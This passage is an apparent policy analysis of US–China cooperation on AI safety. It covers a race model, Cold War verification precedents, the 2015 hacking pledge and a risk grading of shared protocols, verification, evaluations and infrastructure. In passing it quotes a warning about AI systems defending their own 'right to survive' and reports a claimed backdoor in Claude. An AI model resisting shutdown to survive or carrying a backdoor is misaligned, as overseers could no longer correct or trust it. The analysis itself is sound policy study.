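This is not clearly bad news for talks in which rivals compare notes. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the task would be. Companies now publish test scores and outsiders rank their models, so the choice is between teams knowing only their own position and knowing everyone's. In the table, sharing positions makes no difference at full enmity and lowers the risk at half enmity. If skill matters more, with μ at 2, sharing raises the risk for two half-hostile teams from 19 to 23 per cent. So the right policy depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing in some conditions and more secrecy in others, and acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

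The knowledge in the model is about skill, but an exchange about accidents or test methods seems less likely to start a sprint. Among other simplifications, the model assumes a single race with a single winner, and only the winner's carelessness can hurt anyone. In practice, a company in fifth place can also release a dangerous system. The percentages are useful for comparing situations, but not as forecasts.

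The number of companies racing to develop AI may be the most awkward problem for Washington and Beijing. An understanding between the two governments would do little if half a dozen companies kept racing, so each government would have to be able to hold its own companies to its promises.

### Two precedents from the Cold War

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied the case. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets.

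The United States gained from better locks on Soviet warheads whatever the Soviet Union did in return, so it needed no promises or inspections. It also gave up no advantage, because the locks made Soviet warheads more secure but not more powerful. The case is good evidence that the leading country in a race will share a safety device that doesn't help anyone win, but poor evidence that rivals will hold back in the race itself, since both countries went on building warheads.

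The second precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, did set a limit. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in 1974, and it banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, and the official reason for much of the delay was doubt about whether compliance could be checked.

The Americans measured Soviet tests from abroad by the seismic waves the tests produced. In the 1970s they regarded this method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The method also had a known bias, because hot rock deep beneath the Nevada test site weakens the waves and the rock beneath the Soviet sites does not. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than an American one of the same size. According to *The Politics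 of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), American officials corrected for only about half of this difference. Until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

Ronald Reagan wanted another method, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. In 1988 the two countries tried this on each other's territory in the Joint Verification Experiment, which was meant to make it easier to agree on ways of checking the treaty, according to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). Soviet scientists attended an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans went to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in September.

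The Nevada result was a little embarrassing for the United States because the cable measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic sensors, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, within the limit.

The treaty entered its final stage soon afterwards, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Weapons scientists from the two countries had never worked together before, and participants valued the contact more than the measurements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

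The experiment is the best evidence that technical work can build trust between rivals, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes it as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, so better relations came first. Second, the scientists made it possible to ratify a limit that both countries had said for years they were keeping to, and that had lost much of its military importance as missiles became more accurate.

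Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that the experiment helped to delay a better agreement. The cable works only at a site prepared in advance, so it could not detect a secret test and was no use for verifying a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this as an advantage. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a complete ban, so their account comes from one side of the dispute, but what the former official wrote supports it.

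### The 2015 promise on hacking

The closest precedent involving China is a 2015 agreement on hacking. On 25 September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help others do so. They did not rule out spying for national security. There was no inspection system, but private security companies were already counting break-ins for their customers, so outsiders could roughly check whether the two governments kept their promise.

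Nine months later, the American company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for its interests. FireEye found 262 cases of these groups breaking into an organisation's network between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number of networks in which they were active each month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

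The dates do not fit that conclusion very well, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributed it to several causes: Xi was bringing military hackers under central control, security companies had exposed the hackers' methods, and in May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with stealing trade secrets. There was a further drop just before Xi's visit in September 2015, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. In the nine months after the promise, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

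By 2018 the Trump administration was accusing China of breaking the agreement. A 215-page trade report said the theft had continued but gave no specifics, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that the accusations had no factual basis, as VentureBeat's *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement* reported. But Joyce also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *US accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement* (2018).

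In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai give two possible explanations for why the theft resumed. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have been moving the work from easily detected army units to more skilful spies in the Ministry of State Security while taking diplomatic credit for the lull. Or it may have kept its promise until American tariffs and investment limits left it little reason to. Both explanations fit the rise in break-ins in Southeast Asia while they were falling in the United States, because under either one China's restraint depended on what it wanted from Washington.

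Penalties could also have played a part under either explanation. In the summer of 2015 the press reported that Obama was ready to punish Chinese companies and senior officials. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate before Xi's state visit. So the promise followed a threat, as the version of the game with a score of 5 would predict. Counts of detected break-ins could also mislead, since a fall may mean fewer break-ins or better-hidden ones. A monitoring system for AI incidents would have the same weakness.

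Cooperation can also fail without anyone cheating. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. By 2026 rivalry had "derailed official engagement" on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped bring experts from both countries to the centre that July. Neither country wants nuclear material to fall into the wrong hands, but this shared interest did not keep their officials meeting.

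### Objections and replies

#### Talks buy time for the side that is behind

A country that is behind loses little by proposing that everyone slow down, because a pause by the leader gives it time to catch up. It can also use the meetings to ask for chips, as Chinese diplomats did in Geneva, and to find out what the leader is working on. Cooperation with American companies has helped China before. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American companies set up joint ventures in China to reach its customers and hire its engineers, and these gave Chinese technology a significant boost. Microsoft opened a research laboratory there in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company.

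A research laboratory that works on AI every day for decades transfers much more than an occasional meeting of officials. Nothing the two governments have agreed since 2023 requires an American company to delay a model, so the talks have not bought China any time so far. The objection that they buy China time seems right for a future agreement to pause development or limit its scale, unless China also gave up something comparable.

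Talks also give each side information about the other. At the event that Chow reported, Jeannette Chu asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it would also give a Chinese official a good reason to share less at the next meeting.

#### Nobody can check a promise about software

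Instruments all over the world can detect a large underground nuclear explosion, but they can't detect a skipped AI safety test. A government could promise to test its models carefully, tell its companies to hurry, and publish whatever results it liked. If American companies broke a promise, the public would probably learn of it, because competitors, journalists and courts watch them. A one-party state can keep a secret more easily, so an unverified agreement might bind only the American side. Beijing can also deny a breach for a long time, as it did with its 2015 promise on hacking.

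The test ban offers a partial answer. American officials described the uncertainty in their measurements as if it allowed cheating, warning that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below. A cheat also could not choose the direction of the error, so a 200-kiloton test might have looked like 250. A check that often fails can still make cheating not worth the risk, as in the game, where an even chance of detection was enough.

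This helps only where some check exists. Checks on AI are much weaker than earthquake sensors are for nuclear tests, so the objection is sound for any promise that a government would gain from breaking. It has little force against an accident notice, which the receiving country can compare with what is happening in its own networks. It also matters who judges whether an agreement can be verified. Van der Vink and Paine complain that the American agencies that decided whether a test ban was verifiable were themselves opposed to further limits on testing. When an official rejects an AI agreement as impossible to verify, it is fair to ask whether that official would want the agreement if it could be verified.

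#### The Chinese who worry about AI do not make the decisions

Some of the hope for cooperation rests on Chinese scientists whose warnings about AI resemble those of their Western colleagues. Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" could bring disaster. They also quote Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned that a future superintelligence might see people as people see ants. Neither man heads a government ministry, and Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who fear for humanity's existence as a minority. They leave public opinion to later research. An American who reads only such statements could mistake a debate the party permits for party policy.

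American experts do not make the decisions either. Amodei and Bengio both warned the Senate in 2023, and two years later a new administration lost interest in the subject. Experts can still prepare work for leaders to take up later. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, without authority from the American government, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three earthquake monitoring stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, two years before the governments' own experiment. In 1987 the White House turned down a proposal to expand the network officially, but by 1993 American and Russian scientists were running stations across the former Soviet Union. Still, the Soviet Academy could hardly have agreed without Gorbachev's approval. Unofficial work like this is useful when leaders are already inclined to cooperate, but it probably cannot make them want to.

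He Lifeng's role in the 2026 dialogue partly answers the objection, since a vice-premier can give orders to ministries, but Beijing may not control everyone whose behaviour matters. FireEye found that the hacking groups it linked to China included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree. Even if Xi promised restraint in good faith, a group he did not control could use an AI agent to attack an American company.

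#### Talks make China look responsible

Government talks give China the status of one of two powers responsible for the world's safety, which it seems to have wanted in 2023. Critics ask why it should have that status while it breaks other commitments. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an assessment of the Beijing summit for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) finds it ironic that Chinese officials ask both sides to "honor our words". Harding's grievances include industrial espionage, the seizure of islands, the export of fentanyl ingredients and the smuggling of American chips. An agreement can also protect a country that is breaking it, because the officials who negotiated it don't want to announce that it has failed.

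The 2015 agreement is the best evidence for this. If Segal and Laskai's first explanation is right, Xi avoided sanctions and had a successful state visit in return for a change he was making anyway. But refusing to talk has done little to lower China's standing. Dozens of governments joined WAICO without the United States.

Harding's assessment calls the summit a successful "maintenance check" with generally useful results. It does not ask the administration to stop meeting the Chinese, but it recommends holding China to its commitments. That would also apply to the AI dialogue. For example, officials could say publicly when a promised session does not take place. Neither government has explained what happened to the session due in November 2026.

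#### An American lead is safer than an agreement

Many American officials and some companies would rather stay well ahead than rely on Chinese promises. Only a developer with a comfortable lead can spend six months on safety tests without losing its place. If one country is going to set the standards for the most powerful systems, supporters of this view would also prefer it to be a democracy. McGuire's plan to extend the American lead with tighter chip controls follows this reasoning.

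The race model partly supports the argument. When every team knows how far along the others are, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. But it also depends on the trailing team's hostility, meaning how much that team minds losing. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a totally hostile rival can maintain a safety level of 0.3. It could reach 0.6 by doubling its lead or by halving its rival's hostility. If chip controls doubled the American lead but also doubled China's hostility, the leader would be no more careful than before. Nobody can measure these quantities, but Chinese reactions to the controls suggest that they do increase hostility.

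A lead over China also does not give an American company much more time for testing if its nearest competitor is American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google watch one another at least as closely as they watch Alibaba, so they would not necessarily use a longer national lead to test more. Washington would need rules requiring American companies to do so, and federal policy has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises.

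A lead also doesn't prevent accidents that start in the country behind. China's models could be a year less capable than America's and still be good enough to hack into a hospital's computers, and the Americans would want a warning. The United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and it still thought it worthwhile to show the Soviet Union how to lock its weapons.

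## What rivals can share without helping each other compete

The locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s made warheads safer without making them more powerful. The safety benefits of AI research are rarely so easy to separate from its other uses. A technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A weapons maker can use a test of whether a model could help design a pathogen to see how close the model has come. A government that discusses AI with its rival therefore has to choose its subjects carefully.

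Bucknall and colleagues tried to sort the possible subjects by risk. They start by distinguishing two forms of cooperation:

- **Coordination** means that several parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on a common goal, and then act separately. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did this in their statement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.
- **Collaboration** means that the parties do the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model.

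Every agreement on AI between the American and Chinese governments since 2023, including the Lima statement, is a form of coordination, and so is parallel action. The nuclear test measurements that the United States and the Soviet Union made together in 1988 were collaboration, which is usually riskier because it lets one country's engineers into the other's systems.

### Four ways that sharing can backfire

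Bucknall and colleagues list four risks that a government runs when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- **Advancing AI everywhere.** Some safety methods also improve performance. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **Advancing the rival more.** The country in the lead may lose ground if its partner learns more from the work than it does.
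- **Exposing secrets.** These may have little to do with AI. To estimate what AI hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know how those networks work.
- **Giving an opening for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that the two sides build together, or use shared computers for something else.

Suspicion about backdoors already affects relations between the two countries. According to Tsinghua University's CISS, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

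The researchers graded four areas of work against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
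| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They graded each area by reasoning about it, without measuring anything. No grade is worse than "moderate", though a sceptic such as McGuire might well have given worse ones. Several of the researchers also promote cooperation for a living. The order of the areas is more convincing than the grades, because the reasons for it are fairly simple.

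#### Protocols

Protocols, meaning written procedures or definitions, are the safest things for rivals to share because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. A good example is a common definition of an AI incident, stating how serious an event must be before one side reports it, what the report should contain and who should receive it. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel left all of these questions open.

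Standards for protecting model weights are another example. Governments could agree on what a secure system has to withstand without showing each other their own systems, as they already do for encryption equipment through the International Organization for Standardization.

The main danger is political, since governments and companies use standards bodies to favour themselves. World Trade Organization rules require countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that this gives Chinese actors cover to make foreign companies in China follow standards that those actors pushed through the International Telecommunication Union. They consider such misuse the exception. A protocol also has limited value, because writing down common knowledge teaches neither side much. Its main use is to make later messages easier to understand.

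#### Verification

Verification means checking a claim that somebody else has made, such as a company's claim that it trained a particular model on a particular set of data. The verifier learns only whether the claim is true, whereas an examiner might try to find out what data the company used. Verification therefore gives away little and seldom improves anybody's AI.

Rivals could, for example, jointly develop a tool to check how much computing power a company used to train a model. Any limit on training would require such checks. But an inspector who visits a data centre could also learn about its hardware and security, and a rival that helped build the tool could leave a backdoor in it to fake its own compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws in them.

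Joint development, like the 1988 experiment, has the advantage that each government is more likely to trust a method its own scientists helped create. It might also partly answer McGuire's objection that nobody could check an agreement on AI. But mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification work poorly for language models, and the hardware for tracking computing power is at an early stage. So although this work is fairly safe to share, it would not yet support a treaty.

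#### Infrastructure

Infrastructure covers the software and computers that safety researchers use. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is among the safest to share, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used it. A shared computing centre for safety research, which Bucknall and colleagues compare to CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be riskier because a partner could use its processors to build dangerous systems. The more immediate problem for Washington is that the centre would give Chinese researchers the computing power that American export controls are meant to deny them.

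#### Evaluations

Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Suppose American and Chinese testers want to know whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. They would run into three difficulties:

1. The test requires expert knowledge of chemical weapons, which neither government wants to hand over.
2. To find the most a model can do, testers have to coax out its best performance, and developers can use the same tricks to improve their products. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their models.
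3. A precise test gives anyone who wants a dangerous model a score to aim for.

Other kinds of testing carry much less risk. Checking whether a model makes false or biased statements reveals no military secrets. Nor does work on making tests reliable, for example by detecting when a model has already seen the questions during training.

The researchers deliberately did not study benefits, so the grades leave them out. Testing is riskier to discuss than protocols, but the two governments might learn more from it. A Carnegie Endowment commentary of May 2026 recommended that they start with testing, and compared such tests to crash tests for cars. The comparison is imperfect, because developers update a model after release and users discover new abilities in it. The commentary also suggests discussing how to organise red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. That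 seems a sensible place to start, because a government can describe how it runs a red team without revealing what the team found.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. This rule of thumb is sound but hard to apply, because nobody has such percentages in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have been a hard case, because it substantially improved both safety and capability.

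Sheehan also argues that both sides would have something to give. Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power, and Chinese regulators have four years' experience of compulsory registration and testing. He thinks American officials could learn from how the Chinese system operates, though he does not want Washington to copy rules that restrict speech.

### What the two countries already share

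Scientists have been sharing research for much longer than officials have been discussing it. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. In these figures, a paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country, so the national shares overlap.

China can also remain the Americans' leading research partner even as the two countries collaborate less. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* reports that the number of joint US–China papers across all fields has fallen since 2018, when the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative and relations worsened. Over the same period, Chinese scientists wrote more papers with Europeans. It is unclear whether joint research on AI safety has also declined, because Bucknall and colleagues' figures stop at 2022.

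Researchers from both countries also contributed to a larger review, a British-led interim scientific report from May 2024 on the safety of advanced AI. Thirty countries took part. Reviewing published research is one of the safest ways for rivals to cooperate.

#### The science agreement of December 2024

Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed a general agreement on scientific cooperation between the two countries in January 1979. It came up for renewal in 2023 and briefly lapsed during the negotiations. On 13 December 2024, five weeks before Biden left office, the two governments extended it for five years from August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

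According to the US State Department, the renewed US–China science and technology agreement covers only basic research (Martina and Brunnstrom, 2024, *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China*). The department said the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), which include technologies related to AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*.

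That does not quite settle whether American and Chinese agencies could study AI safety together. The agreement's text became public in April 2025. Neither CSIS nor China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) mentions a clause that names AI, though both describe a much narrower scope than before. The State Department, which had described AI as out of bounds, must weigh the risks and benefits of any project that another agency proposes, so a proposal for joint work on testing AI models would probably fail.

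The new agreement applies only to work between governments, so it neither forbids university researchers from writing joint papers nor protects them if they do. Beijing had interpreted the old version as encouraging such work, according to CSIS. China IPR calls the change regrettable, because researchers outside government are often the most exposed when relations worsen.

Even this narrow agreement met opposition. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked Blinken to stop the renewal, and Republicans on his committee argued that China would use the agreement to strengthen its military. The State Department's example of suitable cooperation was earthquake sensor data. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union argued over such data because it showed the size of each other's nuclear tests, so a sensitive subject can become routine. AI has gone from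 routine to sensitive, as American companies opened AI laboratories in China without much fuss in the 1990s.

### Three designs for official talks

Specialists disagree about how much the two governments should try to promise each other. Their proposals fall into three designs:

| Design | Supporter | What the governments would do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practice, with parallel action | Sheehan; MacCarthy and Schonander | Compare risks, tests and safeguards, and promise nothing | Technical staff who meet regularly |
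| Red lines and crisis management | Triolo | Define unacceptable uses of AI and manage crises over them | Shared definitions, company reporting at home and staff to handle warnings |
| Mutual limits | McGuire | Accept constraints on the AI they develop | A wider American lead, and Chinese fear of detection |

#### Exchange of practice

Sheehan calls this design "AI safety in parallel". The two countries would act separately, but talks would help each make its systems safer and see what the other was doing. Without any information about each other's work, he argues, leaders in both countries will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win the race.

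The design does not depend on trust. American officials cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but they can ask detailed questions, which officials who have not worked on the problem will struggle to answer. Sheehan thinks such conversations, combined with a clear view of the other side's interests, help to predict what it might do, though they do not guarantee that it will act.

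MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with a short list of risks: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They want specialists from the responsible agencies to meet regularly, and perhaps to commit to calling each other between meetings when something urgent happens. They oppose making even shared norms a goal.

This design is the easiest to start, but it is also the easiest to dismiss. If each government does only what it would have done anyway, talks can improve its methods and correct its mistaken fears, but they cannot restrain a government that expects to gain a lot by rushing. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and he would leave the talks if Chinese officials used them only to bargain for chips.

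The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms but opposes anything binding. It warns that finance ministries might negotiate formal commitments and measurable targets because these look good at a summit. Finance officials did lead the talks, but the September 2026 texts contain no targets.

#### Red lines and crisis management

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, who imagines a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines in five areas: AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties or groups outside government.

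Some of the five areas are harder than others. Neither government wants terrorists to have an AI system that can design a pathogen, so the lines on biosecurity and outside groups look achievable. Model theft is much harder, because Washington would want to include distillation, which Chinese regulators defended in July as a standard technique. A line on military escalation would require the governments to decide what it means for a human to be "involved", which they have not done since the Shenzhen summit.

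This design needs offices that can recognise when a line has been crossed and staff who can discuss it at short notice. Triolo wants "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise" in the room. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, to the first meeting. Instead, He Lifeng chaired the Chinese side, but Triolo's point applies to any senior politician who comes without specialists.

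MacCarthy and Schonander think that red lines should wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose an intermediate step, a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents based partly on the military maritime talks. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks are a fair model, though they can be interrupted, as when China cancelled them in 2022 before returning in 2024.

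#### Mutual limits

McGuire wants an eventual agreement that would constrain Chinese AI development and place modest limits on American AI. He thinks there are three ways to get China to negotiate seriously. Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. Washington could instead tighten the controls, as he recommends. Or both governments could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came only nine months before the hotline agreement and partial test ban of 1963.

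The main disagreement is over how China would react to falling further behind. McGuire expects it to bargain. Kimmel thinks nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, since China appears to be racing for parity there instead of negotiating from behind. China's growing arsenal supports Kimmel's view. McGuire could reply that China can build its own warheads but still needs American chips. He estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms.

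Even if McGuire is right about China, the United States might not accept limits under his plan. The agreement would come when the United States was furthest ahead and had the most to lose, and an administration that had spent years widening that lead might see little reason to give part of it up.

For now, McGuire wants a narrow dialogue on AI safety, much as his critics MacCarthy and Schonander do. They disagree with him over the "maximum pressure" he wants alongside it. They also accuse him of treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, but he wrote before the Beijing summit that Trump should not seek an agreement on AI safety there, only prepare the conditions for one.

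The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development at their September dialogue. The published results of that session do not mention the idea.

### Where the 2026 agenda fits

The 2026 agenda is closest to an exchange of practices. *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (VOA, 2026) summarises Bessent's plans as comparing how each side evaluates advanced models before release, preserving human control, and creating a direct channel for serious incidents. Neither government would have to change its conduct in return for the other doing so.

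The incident channel resembles part of Triolo's design but lacks its red lines. The governments would warn each other of accidents but have not said which uses of AI they would treat as unacceptable. The agenda includes nothing like mutual limits. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that a "grand bargain" on AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times.

The agenda includes both safer and riskier subjects by Bucknall and colleagues' grades. Defining an incident and setting standards for protecting model weights are both work on protocols, which they consider the safest area. The standards would serve the aim Bessent announced after the Beijing summit, which is to keep advanced models away from groups outside government. Comparing pre-release tests belongs to evaluations, which carry more risk. The two sides could reduce that risk by discussing who reviews the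 results, how often testers repeat a test and how they stop a model from memorising the answers, while leaving out the questions about pathogens.

Someone in each government would have to decide what to leave out. The Asia Society found in June 2026 that neither government had an agency clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models. The American testing process that Trump ordered that month was voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies were competing to lead it. In China, at least eight ministries and other bodies had an interest in the subject, but none had clear authority over it.
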